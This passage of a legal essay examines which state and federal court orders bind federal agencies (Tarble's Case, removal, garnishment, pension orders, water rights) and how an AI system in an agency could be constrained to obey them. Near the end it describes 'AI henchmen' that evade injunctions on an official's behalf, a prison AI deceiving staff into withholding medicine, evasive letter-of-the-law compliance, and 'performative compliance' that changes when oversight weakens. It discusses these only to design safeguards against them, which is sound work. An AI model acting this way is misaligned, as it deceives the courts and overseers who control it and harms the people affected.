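Chief Justice Chase alone dissented. He accepted that a state court might make a mistake but said the Supreme Court could correct it on appeal. He thought that denying state courts the power to decide these cases would stop them from protecting citizens against arbitrary imprisonment "in a large class of cases".

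### If the federal courts were closed

Much of Field's opinion reads as if the Constitution bars state courts from issuing the writ against federal officers, because it derives the rule from the separation between the state and federal governments. But he also noted that federal judges could issue the writ and had no reason to be slower or less effective than state judges. This supports a narrower reading, under which state courts could not issue the writ because the prisoner could seek it from a federal court.

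In *Bonus 209*, Vladeck (2026) called *Tarble's Case* "almost certainly incorrect" and preferred the narrower reading, which was proposed in a leading casebook in 1953. He argued that a constitutional bar conflicts with state courts' practice at the founding and for decades afterwards. It also fits poorly with the accepted view that state courts can generally decide questions of federal law. The Constitution also let Congress choose whether to create any federal courts below the Supreme Court, and if Congress had created none, a constitutional bar would have left most federal prisoners with no trial court to go to.

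If Congress closed the federal courts to some group of detainees, state judges would regain the power to free them under the narrower reading, but not under the constitutional bar. But the Supreme Court might strike down the closure first. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), it held, five to four, that Congress could not take habeas corpus away from prisoners at Guantánamo Bay without providing an adequate substitute or formally suspending the writ.

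*McClung* is a problem for the narrower reading because the Supreme Court barred the state court from granting the Ohio claimant mandamus even though Congress had closed the federal trial courts to his request. But he could still sue for damages or the land, and neither remedy would free a prisoner. *McClung* therefore doesn't show that the Court would leave a prisoner with no court to turn to.

Neither reading lets a state judge free a federal detainee today, because federal courts are hearing habeas petitions, including a very large number from immigration detainees. Designers of an AI system for a detention centre can safely assume that state judges lack this power, but they should record the assumption because an act of Congress could make it false without mentioning state courts.

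### Injunctions

The Supreme Court had a good chance to settle whether state courts can enjoin federal officers in *Brooks v. Dewar* (1941). In 1936 the Interior Department began requiring Nevada ranchers to buy temporary licences, at a uniform price, to graze livestock on federal land. The ranchers sued Brooks, the regional official, in state court, arguing that the statute allowed only long-term permits with individually set fees. The court issued a temporary restraining order. Brooks had the case moved to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back, according to *United States v. Dewar* (1937), a separate suit over the same dispute. The state court then enjoined Brooks from barring the ranchers' livestock, and the Nevada Supreme Court upheld the injunction.

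The government told the U.S. Supreme Court that a state court could not enjoin a federal officer, though it admitted that some of the Court's earlier cases were against it. Justice Roberts wrote that the Court's decisions supported the state court's jurisdiction, but he declined to resolve the "asserted conflict" among them because the ranchers were wrong about the statute. Congress had known about the temporary licences and had repeatedly spent part of the fees, which amounted to approving them.

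The Court has not returned to the question, partly because the government can now move nearly all such cases to federal court before a state judge finishes. Lower federal courts have mostly held that state courts lack the power to enjoin federal officers. They usually rely on *Tarble* and *McClung*, reasoning that an injunction controls an officer as much as mandamus does. In 1960, for example, Alabama sued in state court to stop the U.S. Attorney General from demanding voter registration records, and a federal judge held that the state court could not enjoin him.

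The government can also claim sovereign immunity. In 1976, Congress consented to suits against agencies, but only those brought "in a court of the United States", which excludes state courts. Someone who sues in a state court therefore has to rely on the older theory that a suit against an officer who exceeds his legal authority does not count as a suit against the government.

A state injunction is therefore harder for an AI system to classify than a state habeas order. The government will probably win if it objects. But a state judge who enjoins a federal officer can cite a Supreme Court opinion describing the power as supported by precedent, so the judge's claim to jurisdiction would be hard to call frivolous. The contempt cases suggest obeying such an order for the short time it takes to get a ruling. *Howat* and *Walker* both concerned state court orders, although the people bound were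 not federal officers.

### Subpoenas

Agencies receive subpoenas from state courts in cases to which they are not parties, such as a lawsuit between two companies over a chemical spill that a federal inspector visited. The leading decision on how an agency may respond, *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), involved a subpoena from a federal court. Roger Touhy, a prisoner in Illinois, believed that FBI records would show that the state had convicted him by fraud, and he subpoenaed them from George McSwain, the head of the FBI's Chicago office. A Justice Department order forbade employees to release records without the Attorney General's approval, so McSwain declined to produce them. The judge ordered him into custody until he did.

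The Supreme Court ruled for McSwain. It held that a department head may bar subordinates from deciding whether to release records, given the variety of information in government files and the harm that disclosure could do. It did not decide whether the Attorney General could also refuse to release them. Justice Frankfurter, concurring, assumed that a court could reach the Attorney General by legal process. He wrote that letting the government silence the subordinate and then claim that nobody could serve the superior would be "a fox-hunting theory of justice that ought to make Bentham's skeleton rattle".

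The Court relied on *Boske v. Comingore* (1900), in which the subpoena did come from a state court. As *Who Is Mr. Touhy* explains, a Kentucky court had held a federal tax collector in contempt for refusing to produce a distiller's reports, which Kentucky wanted to help it collect a state tax. The Supreme Court held that Treasury regulations had validly taken away the collector's choice whether to produce them.

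Most agencies now have rules, known as *Touhy* regulations, on who may approve testimony or the release of documents. In *Boeh Gomez v. Gates*, the Ninth Circuit treated *Touhy* as settling that the Justice Department may require employees to get approval before they testify. When a federal court issues the subpoena, several appeals courts let the judge review the agency's refusal, but sovereign immunity generally prevents a state judge from enforcing a state court subpoena. In *Boron Oil v. Downie* (1989), a company wanted an Environmental Protection Agency employee to testify in a private lawsuit in West Virginia. The Fourth Circuit held that the state court could not enforce the subpoena because forcing the employee to testify would in effect compel the government to act. The party seeking the evidence can instead challenge the agency's refusal in federal court under the Administrative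 Procedure Act.

An AI system that manages an agency's records is in much the same position as McSwain. It should not release files just because a judge signed the subpoena, but it also should not destroy them or act as if no one had requested them. Its constraint should not treat every refusal to comply with a subpoena as disobeying a court, or the system could not help a lawyer draft the polite refusal that the Supreme Court upheld.

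### Moving the dispute to federal court

Most of these conflicts never reach open defiance because a federal officer can remove the case, which means moving it from state to federal court. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Tennessee v. Davis* (1880). James Davis, a federal tax officer, was trying to seize illegal stills in Tennessee when, by his account, armed men shot at him. He shot back and killed a man, and the state indicted him for murder. Justice Strong wrote that if states could try such officers and no federal court could step in, any one state could stop the federal government's work. The federal court would still try Davis for a crime under Tennessee law.

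Section 1442 of Title 28 now lets the United States, its agencies and all its officers remove a case to federal court when it relates to an act under colour of federal office. An individual officer must also have a plausible federal defence. In *Mesa v. California* (1989), the Supreme Court refused removal to two postal drivers charged with traffic offences because they denied the offences but raised no federal defence.

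In 2011 Congress clarified that removal also covers side disputes in which a state court issues an order or is asked for one, even when the agency is not a party to the main case. The statute expressly includes subpoenas for testimony or documents. If the order is the only reason for removal, only the dispute about the order moves to federal court. A state murder trial can thus continue while a federal judge decides whether an FBI agent must testify.

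In a civil case, removal takes effect once the officer has filed the notice in federal court and a copy with the state court, which must then stop proceedings. In *Roman Catholic Archdiocese of San Juan v. Acevedo Feliciano* (2020), a Puerto Rico court had ordered the seizure of church assets while the case was in federal court. The Supreme Court held that the original court loses all jurisdiction over a case on removal and that any order it issues before the case returns is void. In a criminal prosecution, the state court may continue after the notice is filed, but it can't enter a conviction unless the federal court sends the case back.

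### Orders that survive removal

Under section 1450 of Title 28, state court orders issued before a case is removed to federal court "remain in full force and effect until dissolved or modified" by the federal district court. Suppose a state judge temporarily forbids a federal housing agency to evict a tenant from a building the agency has taken over, and the agency removes the case two days later. An AI system that treated every state order as void would go ahead with the eviction, and the federal judge now hearing the case could punish that as contempt.

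The agency could answer that section 1450 preserves only the force the state order already had, so an order that the state court had no power to make gains no force from removal. That may well be right. Several appeals courts also hold that when a federal officer removes a case, the federal court takes over only the jurisdiction that the state court had, and so must dismiss the case if the state court had none. But the agency should make these arguments to the federal judge, who can lift the order the same day. It has little excuse for not asking, since it chose that court by removing the case.

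Section 1450 keeps a state court's short emergency order in force after removal, but only for a limited time. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974), a California court temporarily restrained a strike, and the union removed the case to federal court. Months later the union went on strike, and the federal judge held it in contempt. An appeals court threw out the contempt finding, and the Supreme Court agreed because the order had expired. After removal, a restraining order that a state judge issued without hearing the other side expires when it would have under state law or when the federal limit, now 14 days from removal, runs out, whichever comes first. If a state judge issues a 20-day order of this kind on June 1 and the agency removes the case on June 3, the order expires on June 17 instead of June 21, unless the federal judge extends it.

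These rules depend largely on dates, which an AI system can check. It would need to know when the state order was issued, when removal took effect, whether the case is civil or criminal, and what the federal judge has done since, but it could apply the rules without deciding whether *Tarble* was right.

Ignoring all state orders would cause other mistakes. Congress has told agencies to honour certain state orders, including some that withhold pay for child support. Federal officers can also be required to answer an order that they may refuse to carry out, as in *Ableman*.

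### The Boston contempt finding

Wilson Martell-Lebron went on trial in Boston Municipal Court in March 2025, charged with giving false information to get a driver's licence. ICE agents arrested him as he left the courthouse after the first day. Brian Sullivan, the ICE agent who led them, was on the prosecution's witness list. On March 31 Judge Mark Summerville dismissed the charges, held Sullivan in contempt, and referred him to the district attorney for investigation and possible prosecution.

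Reports differ on the reason for the contempt finding. Glaun (2025), in *Federal judge vacates contempt finding against ICE agent*, reported that Summerville accused Sullivan of violating the defendant's right to a fair trial. The government's lawyers described the contempt finding as punishment for the arrest and for refusing to bring Martell-Lebron back. The Dorchester Reporter's *Boston Municipal Court judge finds an ICE agent ‘in contempt’* attributed the finding to Sullivan's failure to appear that Monday. It also reported that ICE had filed for removal before Summerville ruled.

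Leah Foley, the U.S. attorney in Boston, wrote to Summerville that he had "simply no legal basis" to hold federal officers in criminal contempt for doing their duties, CBS News reported. She also warned the district attorney, Kevin Hayden, that she would not tolerate interference with federal agents. In April, federal judge William Young dismissed the matter as moot because the state's lawyers had agreed that the contempt order should not stand. Glaun quoted one of Martell-Lebron's lawyers as saying that the state court might have accepted Foley's legal argument, or that her office might have intimidated state officials.

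No court decided whether Summerville had the power he claimed. If the case ICE removed to federal court was civil, and the removal was complete before he ruled, the contempt finding was probably void. If it was a criminal prosecution, he could have continued up to the point of conviction. The ground for the finding also matters, because an order to return Martell-Lebron would have conflicted with *Tarble*, since ICE held him under federal authority, whereas an order to testify raised the subpoena question.

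Federal officials could still have returned him voluntarily. In *Ponzi v. Fessenden* (1922), Massachusetts wanted to try Charles Ponzi while he was serving a federal sentence, and the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could consent to sending him to the state court. A state judge's demand for a federal prisoner is therefore in effect a request, and an AI system that arranges transport for ICE should refer it to an official who can consent.

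### State measures aimed at federal officers

In October 2025, Timothy Evans, the chief judge of the state courts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, issued a general order prohibiting civil arrests of people attending court unless the officers had a judge's warrant. This signed order came from what is clearly a court, but it did not decide a case or name a federal agency as a party. The system would need to distinguish it from an injunction, even though both are labeled "Order".

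State legislatures have gone further. The Illinois Bivens Act lets people sue federal agents for violating their civil rights during civil immigration enforcement. It is named after a 1971 Supreme Court case that allowed suits for damages against federal officers, a remedy the Court has since almost eliminated. According to Axios' *States testing limits of ICE, CBP agent immunity* (2026), the Illinois law keeps qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated clearly established law. California's Senate passed a similar bill in January 2026, and legislators in Maryland and Colorado introduced nearly identical bills. In Maine, a lawsuit by a man whom ICE wrongfully arrested is testing how far state law can support such suits (De La Hoz, *This Maine Lawsuit is Testing the Boundaries of Suing Federal Immigration Agents*, 2026; Thompson, *ICE Wrongfully Arrested Him*, 2026).

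The Justice Department (2025) announced a lawsuit against the Illinois law that December. The suit argues that Illinois is unlawfully regulating the federal government and discriminating against it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *United States v. State of Illinois*). It also challenges the state's restrictions on arrests around courthouses. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to end the case early, so the government can continue trying to block both laws (Bilyk, 2026, Legal Newsline).

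These damages laws revive the kind of remedy that *McClung* left open in 1821. A judgment under one of them would require an individual agent to pay money but would not require ICE to stop anything, so it would rarely affect what an AI system may do. The lawsuit could affect the system before judgment if a state judge orders the agency to preserve or produce records.

Laws that regulate how officers work are more likely to lead to injunctions. New York has restricted face coverings for federal officers on duty, and on June 22, 2026 the state and the federal government sued each other over the law, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center. The Justice Department's complaint relies on a federal judge's decision to block a similar mask ban in California and a Ninth Circuit ruling that a California law controlling how federal agents operate was probably unconstitutional.

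New York has had more success with an older law that forbids civil arrests in state courthouses without a judicial order. A federal district court dismissed the federal government's challenge to the law, and an appeal was pending in June 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Supporting New York Measures Ensuring Public Safety* (2026). Immigration officers often make arrests on warrants signed by other officers, which would not satisfy this law. An AI system that planned courthouse arrests would therefore have to check who signed each warrant. That duty comes from a statute, so a constraint about court orders does not apply unless a court orders ICE to follow the statute.

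Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Overview of ongoing cases and investigations of individual DHS agent misconduct* lists Minnesota's prosecutions of agents over an immigration operation in the Twin Cities, beginning with *State v. Morgan*, which it calls the first criminal case against an ICE agent. A defendant can try to move the case to federal court and claim immunity for acts that federal law authorised. Until a court accepts the immunity claim, a state judge can set bail conditions like those for any other defendant, such as staying in Minnesota or giving up a gun. If ICE assigned shifts with an AI system that ignored all state orders, the system could send an agent to Texas in breach of bail.

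## Federal laws that tell agencies to obey state courts

Under *Tarble's Case* and related decisions, state courts usually cannot command federal officers, who can also remove most such disputes to federal court. But Congress can consent to state court orders, and it has done so for some routine work. Federal payroll and pension offices must follow orders from state courts, tribal courts and, for some debts, state agencies that are not courts. An AI system in one of those offices that recognised only federal courts would cause its agency to break the law.

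### Child support and alimony

When a parent does not pay child support, a court can garnish the parent's wages by ordering the employer to withhold part of them each month and send it to the other parent. Sovereign immunity once protected federal wages from garnishment, but since January 1, 1975, 42 U.S.C. 659 has removed that protection for child support and alimony. A federal agency must therefore respond to these orders largely as a private employer would. The statute, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Consent by the United States to Income Withholding, Garnishment, and Similar Proceedings*, covers payments including civilian and military pay, federal pensions and Social Security benefits.

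The agency must honour "legal process", which the statute defines by a document's issuer and purpose. The issuer can be any court or administrative agency with "competent jurisdiction" in a state, territory or possession, or a court or agency in a foreign country whose process the United States must honour under an agreement. It can also be an official acting under an order from one of these bodies, or under state or local law. The document must direct a federal body that owes someone money to pay part of it to another person, to meet a support obligation.

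State child support offices can issue withholding notices, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Processing Garnishment Orders for Child Support and/or Alimony* (2002) lists them as issuers, along with Indian tribal courts. A constraint limited to courts would miss the notices from child support offices, even if it included every state court. In a manual for its staff, the Social Security Administration (2006) uses "the court" as shorthand for any issuer. A clerk will understand that, but an AI system that took the manual literally might treat a county child support office as a court for other purposes. A foreign order may not show whether an agreement covers the country that issued it, so the system would also need a current list of covered countries.

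Each agency names an agent to receive these documents. The agent must notify the worker within 15 days and withhold the money within 30, unless state law allows longer. The agency can refuse only on a few grounds, which are listed in LegalFix's copy of the regulation, *Honoring legal process*. For example, it can refuse if the document does not conform on its face to the law of the place that issued it, if it concerns some other kind of debt, or if another court has suspended it. If the worker has appealed, the agency normally keeps withholding the money but does not pay it out until the court says where it should go.

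The Justice Department can also direct an agency not to comply. The agency must then send its objections to the issuing court and tell the person who served the document that the agency will not honour it. So an official who only told an AI system to skip a garnishment would omit the steps that let the other side respond.

### Colonel Morton's pay

In December 1976 the finance office at Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska received a writ of garnishment from an Alabama court. The writ directed the Air Force to withhold $4,100 from the pay of a colonel named Morton for alimony and child support. On an Air Force attorney's advice, Morton told the office that the writ was void because the Alabama court had no jurisdiction over him. The office paid anyway and later honoured further writs.

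Morton had not been domiciled in Alabama at the time of the divorce. When he sued the government in the Court of Claims to recover the money, the trial judge found that Alabama had too few contacts with him to order him to pay. The government relied on section 659(f), which protects it when it pays under "legal process regular on its face". The judge accepted that the writ looked regular, since it was on the usual Alabama form, but held that it was not "legal process" because it did not come from a court of competent jurisdiction. The Federal Circuit also ruled for Morton, on the ground that an agency could not rely on the face of a writ once the worker had warned it that the court lacked jurisdiction over him. Under that ruling, an agency that received such a warning would have had to investigate or risk paying twice.

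In *United States v. Morton* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the government was not liable even if the Alabama court had lacked personal jurisdiction. Justice Stevens conceded that "competent jurisdiction" was ambiguous, since it usually refers to subject-matter jurisdiction but sometimes to personal jurisdiction. He thought the phrase "regular on its face" resolved the ambiguity. Personal jurisdiction depends on facts that a writ does not contain, such as a person's ties to the state. Morton's warning made no difference, because an agency that acted on it would be relying on the worker's statement rather than the writ.

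Stevens also noted that most states protected private employers who complied with a garnishment, and that Congress had wanted the government treated the same way. He added that checking jurisdiction would delay money for families the statute was meant to rescue from destitution. Finally, he cited a regulation that excused agencies from checking personal jurisdiction. Morton objected that the government had issued this regulation only after he sued. Stevens replied that lawsuits often expose gaps in a statute, and that Congress had authorised regulations to fill them.

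Stevens quoted the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit agency, as saying that it does not take "a trained legal mind" to judge whether a writ is valid on its face. Outside facts known to the person carrying out the writ do not affect its facial validity. As a working test, a document is regular on its face if it appears to be the kind of order the issuing court makes and has no defect that a careful clerk would notice.

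The ruling protects the government only if the issuing court had subject-matter jurisdiction over such orders, so it would presumably not cover a support writ from a court that could hear only traffic cases. Stevens also noted that Morton had not complained about the notice he received or his opportunity to contest the writ. The government's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the Air Force had informed Morton he might have defences, and that Morton had consulted two attorneys but never challenged the judgment in Alabama. The decision meant that the finance office was the wrong place to attack that judgment, not that the judgment was valid.

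Congress later allowed creditors to garnish civilian federal pay for ordinary debts, such as unpaid loans. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commercial Garnishment of Federal Employees' Pay* (1995) closely resemble those for child support. Valid process does not need a judge's signature, so an automated system that looked for one would reject documents it had to honour. If the worker files for bankruptcy, the agency must stop any garnishment that the filing suspends, but the garnishment order itself does not change, so a system that checked only the order would miss the suspension.

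### Divorce and federal pensions

Section 659 does not cover the division of property between former spouses, but two other statutes do so for pensions. Under 5 U.S.C. 8345(j), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) must pay part of a retiree's pension to someone else "if and to the extent expressly provided for" in a divorce decree or related court order. 5 U.S.C. 8467 imposes the same duty for the newer pension system, which covers most employees hired since the mid-1980s.

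Under its rules in 5 CFR part 838, *Court Orders Affecting Retirement Benefits*, OPM accepts orders from any court of a state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands or the Virgin Islands, and from "any Indian court". The list omits federal courts, which makes sense because they do not grant divorces. It also omits American Samoa, although section 659 covers every territory and possession. A federal worker can therefore be subject to different sets of tribunals for different payments.

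| Purpose of the order | State courts | Tribal courts | Foreign courts | State agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child support and alimony | Yes | Yes | If an agreement requires it | Yes |
| Ordinary debts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for withholding notices |
| Share of a civilian pension after divorce | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To claim a share, the former spouse sends OPM a certified copy of the order and certifies that it is in force and that no court has amended it, superseded it or set it aside. OPM then decides whether the order is "acceptable for processing", which depends almost entirely on its wording. The order must identify the retirement system, expressly give the former spouse part of the pension, and either direct payment through OPM or leave open who pays. OPM must also be able to calculate the amount from the order and its own files. It rejects the order if it would have to look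 up a state statute or another case to understand the formula.

Suppose an order awards a former wife 40 percent of a $3,000 monthly pension but does not say whether her share comes out before or after deductions. OPM applies the percentage to the gross pension, which gives $1,200 a month. If OPM receives the order on March 10, her share starts to accrue on May 1. OPM would reject an order that awarded "her community property share" with no formula, even if any divorce lawyer in the state could work out what the judge meant.

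Under the regulations, OPM's role is "purely ministerial", meaning it carries out instructions without judging them. A retiree who thinks the order is invalid must get another court order declaring it invalid or setting it aside. Until then, OPM must honour an acceptable order that appears valid, even if both former spouses ask it to pay a different amount.

State courts are responsible for giving the retiree due process, settling disputes and deciding whether orders are invalid. This division of work is sensible because the divorce court can hear both spouses and knows its own law, while OPM has only a file and would otherwise have to master the family law of every state and many tribes. When Congress created the duty in 1978, it also protected OPM from having to pay twice by providing that a payment to one person "bars recovery by any other person".

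If the former spouses send OPM conflicting court orders about whether an order is valid or how much is due, and both come from the same jurisdiction, OPM considers only the later one. If they come from different jurisdictions, OPM follows the one from where the retiree lives, according to its records, or the later one if neither matches. This rule would be easy for software to apply, but it is somewhat arbitrary. A retiree who has moved to Florida may have divorced in Ohio, and the Ohio court may know far more about the case.

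OPM does not obey everything a listed court orders. A state court can redirect part of a pension, but under the regulations it has no authority to stop OPM from paying a pension that a statute requires, and OPM will not honour an order to withhold or delay one. It will, however, honour an acceptable order to pay the pension to the court while a divorce is pending. An AI system in the pension office would therefore need a record of what each court may order, as well as a list of courts.

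### Water rights

Congress has also consented to state court orders that govern federal property. In the western states, whoever first put a river's water to use generally has the first claim to it, so a court has to rank all the users together. The federal government claims water for its dams, forests and other land, and a ranking that left out those claims would settle little. The McCarran Amendment of 1952, in the U.S. Code's *Suits for adjudication of water rights*, lets parties bring the United States into suits to determine or administer the rights to a river system. The government may not claim immunity or argue that state law doesn't apply. The amendment makes it "subject to the judgments, orders, and decrees" of the court, though it can appeal as a private party could.

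The Supreme Court has read this as consent to suits in state courts. In *United States v. District Court for Eagle County* (1971), a Colorado court was determining water rights on the Eagle River. The government argued that Congress's consent did not cover water reserved for a national forest, because the right to that water came from federal law, not state law. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the statute covers water rights the government acquired under state law, by purchase, by exchange "or otherwise".

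An AI system that schedules releases from a federal reservoir may therefore have to follow a state judge's decree. But the consent does not cover every water dispute. In *Dugan v. Rank* (1963), landowners along the San Joaquin River in California sued federal officials over water held back by a dam. The Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply because the case did not include everyone with a claim to the river. A system could not reliably detect that defect from an order's heading, so it would need the agency's lawyers to tell it which decrees cover the reservoir.

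### Why the payment rules work, and where they would not

For garnishments and pensions, Congress and the agencies have listed the tribunals whose orders count, and the paying office checks the document against that list and a few requirements of form. It does not investigate whether the court had power over the worker or decided the case correctly. If the order later proves defective, the government does not have to pay again. The payroll office faces much less risk than James Wilson's sheriff because the statute protects it when it relies on the face of the document. The water statute is similar only in that the government consents to certain courts. In those cases the government's own rights are at stake and it can argue and appeal, so it does not need a payer's protection.

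A payroll office can apply these rules fairly because it owes the same money whoever receives it. An agency under an injunction is usually the losing defendant, and it wants to continue what the judge has forbidden. If it could reject orders for imprecise wording, as OPM does, its lawyers would have a strong reason to look for imprecision. Under the garnishment regulations, an agency also owes no money damages for failing to comply. That does limited harm when the agency is neutral, but it would be a poor rule for one that wants to disobey.

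Mistakes about money are also easier to repair, because money can make up for the loss. An agency can hold disputed wages during an appeal, and a court can direct OPM to adjust later pension payments to make up for earlier ones. Recovery is not certain, though. Morton might have had to pursue his former wife for money she had already spent, and OPM normally applies an amended order only to future payments.

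Other orders, such as an order to reveal information, can do harm that no later payment will undo, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Maness v. Meyers*. An agency that receives such an order needs time to ask for a stay, even if the document looks valid. Obeying after only a quick check of the document is much safer when the order forbids an irreversible act. If a higher court lifts an order against a deportation, for example, the government can still deport the person later.

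## How a hard constraint could define the binding courts

A pension clerk can check whether the court that issued a divorce order is on a list. But proposals for AI systems mostly concern obeying "the law" in general, which is little help when an agency and a judge disagree about whether an order has legal force.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would do those users more harm than good.

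A footnote in the article gives a good reason to build obedience to court orders into the AI system itself. A judge can order an official to keep an AI agent from doing something illegal. But if the agent is a henchman, loyal to the official, it will disobey the order whenever it finds a way to do so without exposing the official to contempt. An injunction is therefore a weaker safeguard against such an agent than against employees who respect courts.

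The authors want AI agents to follow only some laws. They give priority to core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, and leave the full list to later research. They would also let a system run some legal risk, partly because the law is often unclear. A hard constraint about court orders would be stricter because it allows no such risk, but it would cover much less.

One of the paper's examples shows what a constraint limited to court orders would leave out. A state prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight, and the AI system that runs the prison deceives the medical staff into withholding it. His lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, too late to get a restraining order, and his eyesight is permanently damaged. The system would not have violated the constraint, because no judge had issued an order. A law-following system should have refused,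 because the Eighth Amendment forbids prison officials to withhold treatment in this way.

When the law is disputed, the authors hesitate to let an AI system rely on its own reading, which might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would decide, as federal judges already do when they apply unsettled state law. The prediction could not factor in the system's chances of bribing a judge or hiding evidence. The authors admit that prediction helps little with the many rules for the executive branch that never reach a court.

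Prediction can also mislead a system about an order that already exists. In March 2025 a system might have correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would suspend Judge Joun's order restoring the teacher-training grants, but the Department of Education still had to obey the order until the Court suspended it. The system would have needed to predict whether a court would excuse disobedience in the meantime, and under *Howat* and *Walker* a court probably would not.

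Limiting the constraint to court orders makes another of the article's questions easier, namely whether Congress can require executive branch systems to reject the President's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it can, but they want the case to be "airtight". A system can obey an injunction without adopting the judge's view of the law, so the President remains free to say that the judge is wrong. The constraint would still conflict with Baude's theory when the court lacked jurisdiction.

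The other question is whether one district judge could change how every law-following system reads the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country should decide such disputes first. A constraint that covers only orders gives a single judge less power, because the judge's legal reasoning does not bind other agencies. But one injunction could still stop every AI system working on the programme it covers.

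O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could make law-following a condition of funding for agencies' AI agents, and specify what law-following means and how an agency must prove it. The same statute could define which courts' orders bind those agents.

### The workshop and a critic

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that law is a better guide for AI systems than morality in one respect, because it has established ways to resolve disputes authoritatively. An AI system can use that advantage only if it can tell whose decision resolves a dispute. They suggest that a system might predict "what some court(s) will do", but they do not say which courts count or whose orders bind.

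Participants also worried about perfect enforcement. People often resent automatic enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and legislators may never have meant some rules to apply every time. This is less of a worry with an injunction against an agency, because the judge expects full compliance and can change the order if it causes unexpected trouble.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, asks whether a system should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. A system that follows only the letter may do the nearest thing the wording does not forbid. For example, if a judge barred an agency from cancelling grants, the system might leave the grants in place and hold every payment for "review". To recognise this as evasion, it would have to understand the order's purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that understanding purpose requires moral and social judgment,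 which brings back the disagreements about values that law was supposed to avoid.

The objection is strong for a statute, whose authors may be dead, but weaker for an injunction, because the judge still has authority over it and can explain what it covers. A constraint can require the system to get that explanation, at least when there is time.

Hernandez Delgado's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system might learn to act lawfully during tests and behave differently when oversight weakens. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance". A better definition of "court" cannot prevent it, but can make tests more informative. Testers could give the system orders whose status they know, such as an expired order or one from the wrong court, and see whether its behaviour changes when it has reason to think nobody is checking. Hernandez Delgado also wants monitoring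 after deployment, which seems necessary however "court" is defined.

### Developers' rules and federal contracts

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the models follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An agency using one of these models would be a developer or a user, but a court would normally be neither.

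*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, describes the version of the spec from February 2025. Its highest-level rules included "Comply with applicable laws", and its lowest category was "untrusted text". A court order that reached the system by email would presumably have been untrusted text, which the system could consider as information but not follow as an instruction. The order would have mattered only because the higher rule required compliance with the law. An official could then argue that a void order is not an applicable law, and the rule's wording does not settle whether that is right.

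OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) for August 18 describe changes about teenagers, false premises and the models' limits, along with a few small edits, but mention no change about courts.

Federal contracts could also define the binding courts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has written a clause on protecting government data in AI systems. It took effect on October 19, 2026 and covers chatbots and AI agents that handle such data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists new and revised definitions concerning data, kinds of model and subcontractors. Wiley also reports that the clause overrides a contractor's policies and terms of service if they conflict with it. A court-order constraint that appears only in a vendor's terms of service might therefore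 be overridden if it conflicts with the clause, so putting the constraint in the contract is safer.

An earlier draft of the GSA's AI contract clause would have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Defense Department reportedly demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

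The word "lawful" resolves little when the parties dispute a court's jurisdiction. After Judge McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants, the government could have argued that enforcing the cancellations was lawful because she had no power over the case, while the grantees would have argued that her judgment made it unlawful. A contract that uses the word should add that a purpose is not lawful while a binding order forbids it, and should define "binding order".

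### Four possible definitions

A closed list would name the courts, using the statutes that create them. Its main strength is that it is hard to argue around. If the list includes the Tax Court, an official gains nothing by citing *Kuretski* to show that the court belongs to the executive branch. Software can also check a name against a list quickly. But a system with only a list could tell which court issued an order, not whether the order was still in force. It would have kept obeying Judge Joun's order on April 5, 2025, the day after the Supreme Court suspended it.

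A functional test would cover any tribunal that can punish contempt and whose judgments no executive official can revise. This test adapts best to change, since it would cover the immigration courts as soon as Congress took them out of the Justice Department and gave them real independence. Its weakness is that it would also cover courts that have no power over federal agencies. The Wisconsin Supreme Court met the test in *Tarble's Case*, so an army AI system applying it would have released the soldier. Limiting the test to federal tribunals would correct this, but payroll systems would then reject state garnishment orders that Congress has told agencies to honour.

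Lawyers might prefer the phrase "any court of competent jurisdiction". In theory it is the most accurate of the four, because it leaves out every order that is void for lack of jurisdiction, including the Wisconsin one. But it also lets the official in the grant example argue that the court lacked jurisdiction. Five justices later thought Joun probably lacked jurisdiction, so a system using this phrase might have decided on the first day that his was not a competent court. The phrase works better in the garnishment statute because, as the Supreme Court held in *Morton*, that statute protects an agency that relies on the face of the document.

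The last definition combines a list with a presumption. An order that looks regular and comes from a listed court binds the agency until the issuing court or a reviewing court suspends it or sets it aside. This gives the right answer about Joun's order both before and after April 4. It also works for the two tariff rulings of May 2025, when nobody yet knew which court had jurisdiction.

The presumption gives the wrong answer when an order is void but no court has yet said so. In the coal royalty case of 1940, a system using it would have treated the void award against the government as binding until a court said otherwise. The constraint must therefore at least let the system help challenge an order in court.

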